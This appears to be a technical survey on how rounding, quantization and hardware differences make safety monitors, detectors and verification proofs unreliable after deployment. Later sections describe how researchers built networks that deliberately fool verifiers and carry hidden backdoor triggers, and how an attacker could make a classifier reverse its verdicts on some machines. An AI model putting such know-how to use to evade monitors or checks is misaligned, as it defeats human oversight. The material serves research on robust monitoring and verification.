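Neither batch-invariant kernels nor LLM-42 makes different types of GPU produce identical results. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking whether a provider really ran the model it advertised, points out that batch-invariant kernels give identical results only if the model, software and device all stay the same. Anyone comparing results from mixed hardware still has to allow for small differences.

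Cooper and colleagues addressed this with ReproFuse, which loads bf16 weights, converts them to fp32 inside the chip and adds the products in an order that depends only on the size of the matrices. Instead of the tensor cores, it uses basic fp32 instructions, which follow a common standard on every GPU. On the A100, L40S and H100, its matrix multiplications agreed to the last bit in every test.

| Method | Same result in a different batch | Same result on a different GPU model | Cost |
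|---|---|---|---|
| LayerCast | Nearly always | Nearly always | Slower than bf16 |
| Batch-invariant kernels | Yes | No | About 34% slower in SGLang |
| LLM-42 | Yes, for marked requests | No | About 2% with one marked request in 11 |
| ReproFuse | Yes, up to 64 requests | Nearly always | 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, but no tensor cores |

ReproFuse gave identical text on all three types of GPU in 11 of 12 combinations of model and problem set. In the twelfth, the text differed on one problem because ReproFuse does not control the attention kernel. For the same reason, the scores on the H100 differed from those on the other two GPUs, typically by less than 0.00001. A difference that small would very rarely change the verdict of a monitor with a fixed threshold.

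### A repeatable verdict can still be wrong

Determinism makes a monitor easier to audit. An investigator can replay an old decision exactly, and if two versions of a monitor disagree, the batch can't be the cause. But determinism doesn't make the decisions better. Suppose a harmful prompt scores 0.499 with one order of addition and 0.501 with another, and the threshold is 0.5. Fixing the order might make the score 0.499 on every run. The monitor would then miss the prompt every time instead of some of the time, and anyone who found the prompt could rely on it. Similarly, a quantized model that has lost most of its refusals will fail to refuse the same requests on every run.

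Some numerical faults are unrelated to small margins. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three bugs that made the company's Claude models worse for several weeks. One sent requests to the wrong servers, another was a configuration error, and the third began with a mismatch between bf16 and fp32 on TPUs, Google's AI chips.

Claude's software calculated next-token probabilities in bf16, but the compiler (the program that translates code for the chip) moved some of the operations to fp32 to save time. Two parts of the code could then identify different tokens as the most likely. For example, 0.4102 and 0.4098 round to the same bf16 number, so they are tied in bf16 but not in fp32. As a result, the code sometimes dropped the most likely token from the candidates.

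Anthropic had noticed the missing token in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary. But the workaround had been hiding a separate compiler bug, which made a fast approximate method for finding the most likely tokens return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The mismatch therefore caused the August trouble only indirectly. That trouble affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and may have affected two other models.

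The margin rule doesn't protect against such a bug. If the most likely token starts a refusal and the software drops it, the model has to begin with a different token, however large the dropped token's lead was. Anthropic doesn't say whether the bug prevented any refusals.

Anthropic's usual checks, including benchmarks and safety evaluations, did not reveal the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A wrong token may therefore not make the final answer wrong, and the final answer is what a benchmark scores. The evaluations were also noisy, and the three bugs overlapped, causing different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. The compiler bug was especially hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

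Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one and moved more of the calculation to fp32, accepting a small loss of efficiency. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run quality checks continuously on the systems that serve its users.

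## What goes wrong on phones, embedded chips and other edge hardware?

Edge hardware means phones, cameras, drones and other devices that run a model themselves instead of calling a server. On these devices, the same quantized file can work on one processor and fail completely on another. The clearest example is a detector for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a language model reads. In *edge-guard*, the detector's developer, orel12, ran one int8 file on two processors and kept the threshold chosen in fp32.

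| | ARM chip | x86 chip without VNNI |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 1.1% | 100% |
| Average change in score | 0.001 | 0.43 |
| Change in PR-AUC | −0.0001 | −0.24 |

On older x86 processors without VNNI, a group of instructions for 8-bit neural-network arithmetic, the detector flagged every harmless prompt. Its ranking, measured by PR-AUC (a metric similar to AUROC), was so much worse that a new threshold could not have fully repaired the detector.

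This measurement comes from one developer, orel12, who tested an experimental model. orel12 warns against deploying the model in its current form because it flagged 35.1% of 433 harmless prompts containing words such as "ignore" or "pretend". But the fault measured here is well known, and the documentation of two common programs for running neural networks describes it.

People quickly notice a monitor that blocks everything. If the same fault had lowered the scores instead, the detector would have stopped flagging prompts, which looks normal when nearly all prompts are harmless.

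### A sum that does not fit in 16 bits

Integer addition gives the same result in any order, so int8 arithmetic should avoid the order-dependent results of floating point, but only if every partial sum fits in its storage.

In the format that caused the trouble, activations are unsigned 8-bit integers (0 to 255) and weights are signed ones (−128 to 127). On x86 chips without VNNI, ONNX Runtime uses a fast instruction that multiplies two activations by two weights, adds the products and stores the sum in 16 bits. The largest signed 16-bit integer is 32,767, but the sum can reach

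2 × 255 × 127 = 64,770

A sum above 32,767 saturates, which means the chip stores 32,767 instead. For example, activations of 200 and 180 with weights of 100 and 90 give 20,000 + 16,200 = 36,200, so the chip loses 3,433, or 9.5% of the true value. Rounding errors mostly cancel because they go in both directions, but saturation always pulls a sum toward zero.

Saturation occurs only when both products are large and have the same sign, so the ONNX Runtime project considers it harmless in most models. The risk is greater with per-channel quantization, which gives each output channel its own weight scale. The largest weight in every channel then falls near the end of the 8-bit range, rather than only the largest weight in the layer. The project therefore advises developers who use per-channel scales on these chips to also limit the weights to 7 bits. orel12's file had per-channel scales and 8-bit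 weights.

With 7 bits, weights run from −64 to 63. The sum's magnitude is then at most 2 × 255 × 64 = 32,640, which fits. orel12 reports that converting the model again with this option, called reduce_range, fully restored the detector. However, the option doubles the width of each weight step. Storing the weights as unsigned 8-bit integers also avoids saturation.

A developer could also leave the monitor unquantized on old chips, which lack the instructions that make int8 fast. According to ONNX Runtime, a quantized model may even run slower on these chips than the original. If the fp32 version fits in memory, quantizing it may bring no benefit.

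### How to find saturation, and how common it is

*Saturation (overflow) Issue Workaround*, in the documentation for OpenVINO, Intel's toolkit for running neural networks, describes only one way to detect the fault, which is to run the model on both an affected and an unaffected processor. The main sign is an accuracy gap of more than 1%.

That limit is too loose for a monitor because recall can fall sharply while accuracy barely changes. A better test compares recall and the false-positive rate on both processors at the threshold the monitor will use.

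Most models show no such gap. OpenVINO's *Model Accuracy* lists how much accuracy 15 networks lost in int8 on an older type of chip without VNNI and on a chip with it. No network lost more than 0.88 points on the older type. Six lost more there than on the VNNI chip, seven lost less and two lost the same. The six include two MobileNets, which are designed to be small, and OpenVINO warns that efficient networks with little redundancy are more vulnerable. Monitors for edge devices are often networks of this kind. Intel's conversion tool also limited the first layer's weights to 7 bits by default, so the published losses may already reflect a partial fix.

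### Activation ranges fixed in advance

Many phones and embedded boards run networks on a neural processing unit (NPU), a chip built for this purpose. Dhahri and Urban (2025), in *Quant-Trim in Practice*, point out that many NPUs accept only 8-bit weights and activations, with every activation range fixed before deployment. Each vendor's compiler chooses scales and clipping values in its own way, which the vendor often doesn't disclose.

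Dhahri and Urban ran the same image classifier on two accelerators. It classified 64.3% of images correctly on one and 62.7% on the other, compared with 62.3% in fp32. The chip with the higher accuracy had nearly twice the logit error of the other. Good accuracy on a device is therefore no evidence that a monitor's scores stayed the same or that its threshold still works. Their training method, which simulates rounding and clips extreme weights, reduced the squared logit error by 66% on one chip and 24% on the other.

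The developer usually calibrates these ranges on a few hundred ordinary inputs, and the chip clips any value outside them. Rare, dangerous inputs are the most likely to produce such values, because the sample contains few or none of them. Suppose a monitor's highest score during calibration was 6 and its alarm threshold is 8. The chip clips every higher score to 6, even when an extreme input should score 11, so the alarm can never sound.

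Raju (2026), in *Achieving Near-Zero-Overhead Multi-Model Hierarchical Classification in Real-Time Detection Pipelines*, shows how much a range that is too narrow can harm a classifier. The classifier judged two yes-or-no attributes of people in images. It ran on the accelerator inside NVIDIA's Jetson Orin NX, a small computer for drones and robots. The test used about 2,000 images and a fixed threshold of 0.5.

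| Version | Accuracy | AUROC, attributes A and B |
|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 94.5% | 0.986 and 0.983 |
| 8-bit, automatic ranges | 75.0% | 0.836 and 0.859 |
| 8-bit, ranges set by hand | 94.0% | 0.975 and 0.973 |
| 8-bit, quantization-aware training | 95.0% | 0.984 and 0.978 |

The automatic method searches for the range that keeps the overall distribution of activations closest to the original. According to Raju, it set the limits too low, so larger activations were clipped and the error spread through the network's 34 layers. AUROC also fell sharply, so changing the threshold would not have fixed the problem.

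Setting the ranges by hand took minutes and no training. Raju's network caps most activations at 6, so −8 to 8 was a safe range for intermediate values. But Raju limited the final logits to between −1 and 1, and a logit of 1 corresponds to a probability of only 0.73. If the chip clips the logits as described, a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would make the same decisions, but one with a threshold of 0.9 would never fire. The clipping would also create ties among the most confident scores, which may be why AUROC fell although accuracy hardly changed.

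Quantization-aware training recovered all the lost accuracy and made the choice of range matter much less. When Raju used the same type of automatic calibration before this training, the final accuracy was 94.5%. These results come from one network and a private dataset, and half a percentage point is only about ten images.

### A range that was too wide

A range can also be so wide that it leaves too few steps for the values inside it. *EdgeZSAD* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found this fault in a detector that inspects photographs of manufactured products and raises an alarm if its anomaly score is above a threshold. The detector was run on three boards with Qualcomm chips.

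The detector has 24 attention blocks, each of which computes queries, keys and values in one step. The conversion software gave the values the range of the combined output. In half of the blocks, this range was more than 8.5 times as wide as the values needed, and in the worst block it was 36 times as wide.

The wide range should have been harmless, because the file specified 16-bit activations. At that precision, the values in the first block still had about 11,000 of the 65,535 steps. But the chip appears to convert them to 8 bits before using them, which leaves only about 43 of 255 steps. On the chip, the block's error was 3.55% with the wide range and 1.26% with a better one. Testing only in simulation would have missed the fault, because when Cho and colleagues simulated the file on an ordinary processor, the error was 0.92% with either range.

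To see how this affected the alarms, the team set each version's threshold to flag 30 of 608 normal images (4.9%) from one dataset. They then tested each version on MVTec AD, a standard set of photographs covering 15 types of object and material. MinMax and MSE are two ways of choosing the other activation ranges.

| Version | Defects missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit floating point | 20.3% | 10.1% |
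| Quantized, MinMax | 21.3% | 7.6% |
| Quantized, MinMax, corrected | 20.0% | 11.2% |
| Quantized, MSE | 22.2% | 5.5% |
| Quantized, MSE, corrected | 19.4% | 10.7% |

Before the correction, both quantized versions missed more defects and raised fewer false alarms. With MSE, false alarms fell by almost half, while AUROC fell only from 96.4% to 96.2%. All five thresholds had given the same false-positive rate on the normal images used to set them. Resetting a threshold on one set of harmless inputs doesn't guarantee the same false-positive rate on another.

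The team also tried a third way of choosing ranges and tracked which individual defects the detector missed. Of 986 defects that the floating-point detector caught, the quantized version missed 38 and the corrected version missed 4. The correction needed no retraining and made the detector about 3% to 8% slower. In one test, the corrected version was still about twice as fast as the 16-bit floating-point version.

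### Unfamiliar conditions

Cameras on edge devices have to cope with fog, glare and dirty lenses, which ordinary test sets seldom include. *Recti-Q* (Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin, 2026) tested whether image classifiers with 4-bit weights handle such conditions as well as the original models. The table shows accuracy, with the last column giving results after the team added a small correction layer trained on ordinary images.

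| Model and test images | Original | 4-bit | 4-bit with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-small, ordinary photographs | 79.9% | 78.9% | – |
| DeiT-small, altered contrast | 39.5% | 33.8% | 36.5% |
| DeiT-small, random noise | 33.2% | 28.9% | 29.3% |
| DeiT-small, sketches | 68.6% | 64.6% | 65.7% |
| ResNet-50, impulse noise | 19.8% | 19.7% | 27.0% |

DeiT-small lost less than one point on ordinary photographs, about 4 points on sketches and 5.6 points when the contrast was altered. These are the worst cases the team found, so the average loss is smaller.

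Most of ResNet-50's weights were apparently never quantized, so its far greater apparent robustness is misleading. Its file shrank only from 98 to 91 MB, about what quantizing the last layer alone would save. The correction raised its accuracy by 7 points although there was almost no quantization loss to repair, so part of the benefit must come from the extra training. Adding the same layer to the original DeiT-small would show how much of the quantized model's recovery also comes from extra training.

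In *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025) reached a partly different conclusion after more than 700,000 evaluations of ten models that match images with text. The 8-bit versions that had lost less than 2% of their accuracy on ordinary images were slightly worse than the originals on sketches and unusual photographs, as in *Recti-Q*. But they were 8.9% better on average on images with artificial noise, blur or changes in contrast. Bouguerra and colleagues suggest that rounding obscures fine detail, so the model relies more on coarse shapes that noise doesn't disturb.

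The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement about noise. *Recti-Q* used 4-bit weights and the strongest level of corruption. Bouguerra and colleagues used 8 bits and a medium level, included models retrained for quantization, and left out failed conversions. Failures were common with the simplest post-training method, which reduced the model's accuracy by more than 5% in 62% of cases. A method that first rotates the activations to spread outliers over many dimensions failed in only 5.6%.

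### Detectors for unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector flags inputs that look unlike the model's training data. A simple one checks whether the classifier's highest probability is unusually low. Bouguerra and colleagues tested six detection scores. When conversion to 8-bit succeeded, the detectors usually kept their AUROC and sometimes improved slightly. AUROC had a correlation of 0.994 with the classifier's accuracy, so a large loss of accuracy suggests that the detector has deteriorated too.

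But the old threshold may stop working even when AUROC is stable. When the team quantized both the text and image halves of the model without retraining, the average gap between the model's confidence and its actual accuracy nearly doubled. Multiplying all logits by one newly fitted number brought this gap below the original models' gap. The rescaling also changes the confidence scores, so a threshold set beforehand no longer applies.

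These experiments simulated quantization, and Cho and colleagues' results show that a real chip can behave differently. An older study aimed at edge hardware, *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications* (2021), converted three detectors to int8, including a new one meant for a Raspberry Pi (a small, cheap computer) with an added Google accelerator. At least one of the other two could not run on that hardware. All three became slightly worse, and the loss was larger than is usual for image classifiers. This is probably because a classifier only needs to give the right class the highest score, while these detectors put the network's outputs into a formula whose exact value matters. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) similarly found that the language model LLaMA-7B detected unfamiliar text about as well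 in fp16 as in fp32, but less well in int8.

### Hashes that have to match exactly

Small differences between devices matter most when a monitor requires an exact match. In 2021, Apple proposed checking photographs for known child abuse images before they were uploaded to iCloud. Its NeuralHash network turns each picture into a 96-bit code, called a hash, which the system would have compared with a database. The hash should stay the same if someone resizes or slightly edits the picture. Apple withdrew the proposal after criticism over privacy and security.

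A programmer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar extracted the NeuralHash network from Apple's software and warned that different iOS devices produce slightly different hashes. Ygvar attributed this to floating-point errors, which depend on the hardware and build up over more than 200 layers. Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* quotes this warning and points out that Apple would have to make the results consistent or add every possible variant to the database.

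Ygvar didn't say how often the hashes differ, but even rare bit flips could change many of them. Each of the 96 bits records whether a computed number is above or below zero, and an exact match requires every bit to agree. If each bit had a 0.1% chance of flipping between devices, independently of the others, about 9% of pictures would get a different hash.

Accepting near matches would fix this but produce more false matches. Counting the hash itself, 4,657 possible hashes differ from a given 96-bit hash in at most two bits, so allowing two differences would make an unrelated picture with a random hash 4,657 times as likely to match. That chance would still be tiny, but the hashes of real pictures are not random, and researchers soon constructed unrelated images with the same hash.

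### A small filter in front of a quantized model

If quantization has weakened a phone model's refusals, a separate filter can block harmful requests before they reach the model. *LiteLMGuard* (Nakka, Dani and colleagues, 2025) builds one from ELECTRA, a text classifier with about 15 million parameters. The filter passes on only the prompts it labels as answerable. Because it doesn't depend on the language model's weights or activations, it works with any model, including one that someone has tampered with to misbehave after quantization.

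The filter correctly classified 97.75% of the prompts in its own test set. The published rates correspond to 7 of 240 harmless prompts blocked and 4 of 248 harmful ones allowed through. The team then tested the filter with seven small quantized models, using 50 harmful prompts from one dataset and 120 from another, sent both directly and with two jailbreak methods. Without the filter, three of the models answered more than 80% of the direct requests. The filter reduced unsafe answers by at least 87% on average and took about 135 milliseconds per prompt on three phones.

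Nakka and colleagues also report a filtering accuracy of 94%, second only to Google's ShieldGemma among the guard models they compared. But all the prompts in that test were harmful, so the figure is recall, and a filter that blocked everything would score 100%. The only evidence on false alarms comes from the 240 harmless prompts, which came from the dataset the team built to train and test the filter. Harmless prompts with alarming words, like those that orel12's detector misclassified, would be a harder test.

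The filter is small enough that a phone could run it without quantization. At 32 bits per weight, its 15 million parameters take up about 60 MB, compared with 440 MB for the 4-bit Llama Guard 3-1B. Running it unquantized would avoid both integer saturation and badly chosen activation ranges. However, the filter checks only prompts, so it would miss a harmful answer that a tampered model gives to an innocent question.

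## Does a proof about a neural network hold once the network is deployed?

A proof about a neural network holds after deployment only if it covers the arithmetic the deployed network uses, and most proofs assume exact real numbers. For ordinarily trained networks in fp32, the known failures involve inputs that researchers had to search for. Someone who supplies the network itself can cause much worse failures. Methods that account for rounding now exist for small networks, but not for large language models.

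### What a robustness proof states

Most of these proofs concern robustness. An input x is robust at radius r if every input within distance r of x gets the same class as x. For images, the distance is usually either the largest change to any pixel or the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If a monitor flags an image that is robust at radius r, it will also flag any altered version within distance r. The monitor may still be wrong to flag the image, because robustness doesn't imply that the class is correct.

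Testing can't establish robustness, because there are too many nearby inputs to try. A verifier is a program that analyzes them all at once. It is sound if it never certifies a non-robust input as robust. A complete verifier will also, given enough time, find either a proof or a counterexample in every case. Incomplete verifiers leave some cases undecided but usually run faster.

Even a very simple proven property can fail in floating point. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks apply to each neuron's value:

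SoftSign(x) = x / (|x| + 1)

In exact arithmetic, SoftSign, x / (1 + |x|), never decreases as x grows. But in fp32, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, while the larger input 15.0000029 gives 0.93749994. Adding 1 to the larger input gives 16.0000029, which fp32 rounds up to 16.0000038, so the quotient is too small.

### Inputs that break a verified claim

A complete verifier certifies an input even if the worst nearby input keeps its class by the tiniest margin, and that margin can be smaller than the rounding error. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this to attack MIPVerify, a complete verifier:

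1. They dimmed a test image until MIPVerify only just certified it as robust.
2. They used MIPVerify to find the nearby image that came closest to changing class.
3. They made tiny random changes to that image, staying within the radius, until rounding pushed it into another class.

Jia and Rinard tested the attack on two small image classifiers, one for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and one for CIFAR-10. They used 32 images from each dataset and five implementations of convolution available in PyTorch. The attack succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases and worked at least once against every implementation on both datasets. The most vulnerable implementation used the Winograd algorithm, which is fast but rounds more. The attack succeeded against it on 7 of the 32 digits and 25 of the 32 CIFAR-10 images. These rates don't show how often a proof fails in ordinary use, because they had moved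 every image to the edge of what MIPVerify would certify.

Jia and Rinard reject the fix of proving robustness at a radius of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999, because nobody has shown that this gap is wide enough and a network's design can make its rounding errors much larger. Incomplete verifiers give some protection because they are conservative. CROWN, for example, certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the dimmed ones, so the attack had no certificates to refute. But when Jia and Rinard chose the network's weights themselves, CROWN certified a network that failed on all five implementations.

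### Networks built to pass verification

*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea of choosing the weights. It describes a network with a neuron whose largest value is ω − ω + 1, where ω is an enormous weight. The exact answer is 1, but double precision can't store every whole number above 2⁵³, so if the 1 is added to ω first, it disappears and the result is 0.

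The network adds the 1 last and computes the correct result, but the solver inside MIPVerify adds the numbers in a different order. MIPVerify therefore reported that the neuron was always off and that every input belonged to one class, although some inputs belonged to the other. Zombori and colleagues tried 8,500 combinations of settings with three solvers, and MIPVerify was wrong every time.

A weight of 2⁵⁴ is easy to notice, so Zombori and colleagues spread it over 20 or 50 layers as a product of ordinary-looking weights. At least 92% of these networks still passed verification at the smallest ω tested, and all of them passed at larger values. The researchers also showed how to attach the neuron to a normal digit classifier as a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. A top-left pixel brighter than 5% of the maximum would trigger it, and the classifier would pass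 verification as before. Very small changes to the weights disable this particular attack, but the researchers expect that others are possible.

MIPVerify failed partly because of its own rounding, but a verifier with exact arithmetic can also certify a dangerous network. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) describes a later attack triggered by the environment in which the network runs, such as its precision or order of summation, rather than by an input. In fp32, a neuron that adds 16,777,216, −16,777,216 and 1 gives either 1 or 0, depending on the order. An attacker could use this neuron to reverse a classifier's verdicts on one machine but not on another. Because the batch size can change the order, the reversal could also depend on how busy a server is.

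The same weights can define different functions, depending on the arithmetic used to run the network. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, call this arithmetic the network's interpretation, which could be exact real arithmetic, fp32 or 8-bit integers. A property proved under one interpretation may be false under another. Zombori and colleagues argue that a verifier should examine the network as computers run it, in floating point, and allow for any order of addition.

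### A robustness check that takes milliseconds

Murray's certifier comes close to that goal for one type of network. It builds on an older method that uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function can change. If L is the Lipschitz constant of the margin between two classes, moving the input by a distance of 1 changes the margin by at most L. An input is therefore robust at radius r if, for every competing class,

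margin > L × r

If L is 5 and r is 0.3, the margin can fall by at most 1.5, so an input with a margin of 2 is robust.

The certifier calculates L once for each network, from the largest factor by which each layer's weights can stretch a vector. After that, each input needs only one run of the network and a few comparisons. The basic check took 2 to 8 milliseconds on a laptop processor, which is fast enough for some monitors to use while running. These monitors could send any verdict without a certificate to a slower check or a fallback.

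Rounding matters in two places, the first of which is the certifier's own calculation. If its value of L is even slightly too small, it could produce a false certificate. Tobler and colleagues avoided this by using exact fractions, but calculating L for a CIFAR-10 network took tens of hours. Murray does the most demanding part in double precision, tracks the rounding error and adds it to the result, so L is never too small. This calculation took 19.5 seconds.

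The second place is the network itself. L is usually too large anyway, so one might hope that the safety margin this creates also covers the network's rounding. Murray tested this on Tobler and colleagues' certifier and found 30 counterexamples for each of three networks in each of three formats:

| Format | Radii at which certificates failed |
|---|---|
| Double precision | about 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
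| fp32 | about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| fp16 | about 0.0004 to 0.009 |

In fp32, these radii are far below the 0.141 to 0.3 normally used for these networks. At the normal radii, Murray searched for ordinary 8-bit images that would refute a certificate in fp32 and found none. The search could have missed some, but its result suggests that a real-number certificate is usually good enough for an honestly trained fp32 network.

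A proof about a neural network can fail in deployment if someone has tampered with the network. Murray added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and adjusted the output layer to subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic, this changes almost nothing. In fp32, neighbouring numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so adding a million rounds away fine detail that the subtraction can't restore. The classifier's accuracy was 98.33%, compared with 98.40% before the change, and the old certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of those images, Murray found another image within that radius that the classifier labelled differently. Similar changes to the other two classifiers produced 204 and 370 false certificates.

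### Adding the rounding error to the condition

A larger L can't solve this problem, because rounding can make the output jump by a fixed amount between two inputs that are almost identical. The ratio of the jump to the distance then has no useful limit. Murray therefore keeps L for exact arithmetic and adds two separate allowances for rounding:

margin > L × r + E₁ + E₂

The allowances connect the computed margin at the original input to the computed margin at any nearby input:

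1. The exact margin at the original input is lower than the computed one by at most E₁.
2. Moving to the nearby input lowers the exact margin by at most L × r.
3. The computed margin at the nearby input is lower than the exact one there by at most E₂.

If the margin is still positive after all three reductions, the class stays the same. In the example above, L × r was 1.5, so with allowances of 0.10 and 0.12, the margin has to exceed 1.72. An input with a margin of 2 is still certified, but one with a margin of 1.6 no longer is.

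Murray calculates the allowances layer by layer. If D is the largest possible rounding error in one layer's outputs, the limit for the next layer is

new D = α × D + β

Here α is roughly the most that the layer can stretch an error it receives, and β is the new rounding error that the layer adds. The calculation also has to show that no number overflows. The new error depends mainly on how many products each neuron adds up. If a neuron adds n products, the relative error, measured against the sum of their absolute values, is at most

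(1 + u)ⁿ − 1

where u is the largest relative error of a single rounding. For the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, this is about 0.018% in fp32 but about 350% in fp16. The bound holds for every order of addition, so a larger batch that merely reorders the sums can't invalidate an fp32 certificate.

### What the corrected check costs

Murray ran the old and corrected checks on the full test sets of six networks. HIGGS is a physics dataset, and the two EMNIST sets contain handwritten letters and digits. The last column also uses measurements from running the same network in double precision. These give the actual sizes of the rounding errors and activations for a given input, so the allowances can be smaller.

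| Test set | Certified, exact arithmetic | Certified, fp32 | Certified, fp32 with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |
| HIGGS | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 77.8% | 74.1% | 76.2% |

The corrected check rejected every certificate for which Murray had found a counterexample, and it certified nothing at the normal radii for the three networks Murray had tampered with. For networks that had not been tampered with, it reduced the share of inputs certified by 0.2 to 6.1 percentage points on five of the test sets and by 27.2 points on CIFAR-10.

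The CIFAR-10 loss comes from the size of the inputs relative to the radius. The network's size doesn't explain it, because the EMNIST-ByClass network has the same design and loses only 1.2 points. The rounding allowance grows with the length of the input vector, while L × r grows with the radius. A typical CIFAR-10 input is about 207 times as long as the radius, compared with 35 times for EMNIST-ByClass. A designer who wants certificates at a very small radius should therefore expect to lose more of them to rounding.

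In fp16, the corrected check certified nothing on any of the networks. The bound becomes useless once n × u reaches 1, so the certifier rejects such networks. This happens at 2,048 inputs per neuron in fp16 and, by the same formula, at 256 in bf16. The worst-case bound is too pessimistic to prove anything in fp16, so a network that fails the check may still be robust. Many chips multiply fp16 numbers but add the products in fp32, which reduces the error, and Murray suggests modelling this next.

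A certified classification can also be wrong. On CIFAR-10, 46.1% of the images were certified in exact arithmetic, but only 36.0% were both certified and correctly classified, so more than a fifth of the certificates guaranteed that a wrong answer was stable.

The method has other limits. The six networks were trained with a method designed for this kind of certificate, so an ordinary network might get far fewer certificates. Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq but did not prove that the certifier, which is written in Python, follows it. The main theory also assumes standard rounding, including for extremely small numbers, but TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, replaces some of those numbers with zero in fp32. Murray gives larger allowances that cover this but has not checked that part in Rocq.

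### Other verifiers that account for rounding

Murray compared the certifier with ERAN, the only other public tool known to account for floating-point rounding on networks of this size. ERAN's standard fp32 mode verified 90.5% of the images in the MNIST test set but at most 0.02% in each of the four other image test sets. Even when Murray changed ERAN to count less of the rounding than it should, it kept only 1.3% to 70% of its exact-arithmetic results on those four sets, compared with 77% to 99.5% for Murray's method with measurements.

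The results differ because Murray adds the rounding error once, to the final margin, while ERAN adds it to every product in its analysis, so the error accumulates through the layers. On CIFAR-10, ERAN scored 41.3% assuming exact arithmetic, compared with Murray's 36.0%, but its score fell to 3.0% when it accounted for fp32 rounding. The comparison is not exact, because ERAN checked a smaller set of nearby inputs.

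Another approach is to translate the network into C and check the code with a general program verifier. This can cover details that a mathematical model of the network leaves out, such as how the code computes a square root. Manino and colleagues tested eight such verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code, ranging from single functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the examples, a wrong one on 3% and none on the rest, so about one in five of their verdicts was wrong. The tools also couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time.

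### Why each bit width needs its own proof

Integer arithmetic avoids much of this difficulty, because the order of addition doesn't matter unless a sum saturates. A verifier can therefore model exactly what the chip computes. For this reason, Jia and Rinard suggest quantized networks as one remedy. But the proof then has to be about the quantized network itself, at the bit width it will use when deployed.

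It may seem that a property proved at 6 bits should also hold at 8, because 8 bits are more precise. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, showed in 2020 that this is wrong. The reason is that rounding can move a number up at one precision and down at the next. Suppose a monitor should raise an alarm at a score of 0.3 or more, and the exact score is 0.32:

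| Bits after the binary point | Stored score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.32 | yes |
| 3 | 0.375 | yes |
| 2 | 0.25 | no |
| 1 | 0.5 | yes |

The alarm works with one or three bits but not with two. Giacobbe and colleagues built a network with four hidden neurons that shows the same pattern. One input is robust with one or three fractional bits but not with two, and another is robust only with two. The three-bit version gives the same results as exact arithmetic, so a proof using real numbers would be wrong about the two-bit version for both inputs.

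*Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) similarly found that some safety properties of two small classifiers held at certain bit widths and failed at others. Consistent with the margin rule, the paper suggests that these properties were already close to failing, so any small change in the network could reverse the result.

### Solving for a counterexample in integers

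To verify a quantized network exactly, a tool encodes all of its arithmetic as constraints, and a solver searches for an input within a given radius of the original that gets a different class. If the solver proves that none exists, the original input is robust within that radius. Giacobbe and colleagues encoded the arithmetic bit by bit. On a digit classifier with 890 neurons, quantized to 6 to 10 bits, their solver found every attack within 16 hours, with a median time of 3 hours and 41 minutes. They also found that methods that did not model the exact rounding produced more false conclusions as the number of bits fell.

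Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *QVIP*, turned the problem into an integer linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities whose unknowns must be whole numbers. Rounding fits this form well. If a neuron's scaled sum is 3.3, its rounded value y must satisfy

3.3 − 0.5 ≤ y ≤ 3.3 + 0.5

and the only whole number in that range is 3. Extra yes-or-no variables describe the clipping at the smallest and largest values. The number of constraints is at most four times the number of neurons, and the tool first calculates the range of each neuron so that it can leave out clipping that never happens.

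QVIP was about 100 times as fast as the best earlier tool and handled networks with 858 to 894 neurons, quantized to 4 to 10 bits. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy stayed about the same at different bit widths, while robustness improved greatly with more bits. These networks had gone through quantization-aware training, so such training doesn't remove the need to check robustness separately.

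Exact verification is hard for both real-number and quantized networks. For real numbers, the usual problem is NP-complete, which means that finding a counterexample can take extremely long but checking one is quick. Henzinger and colleagues proved that the problem for quantized networks is PSPACE-hard, which most computer scientists believe is harder still. However, their proof uses numbers that can have exponentially many bits. With a fixed width such as 8 bits, running the network once is enough to check a counterexample, so the proof doesn't show that verifying ordinary 8-bit networks is PSPACE-hard.

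A more practical difficulty is that rounding changes the shape of the functions a solver must handle. Many networks use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In exact arithmetic, such a network computes a function made of straight pieces, which solvers for linear problems handle well. Rounding turns each piece into a staircase with many small steps.

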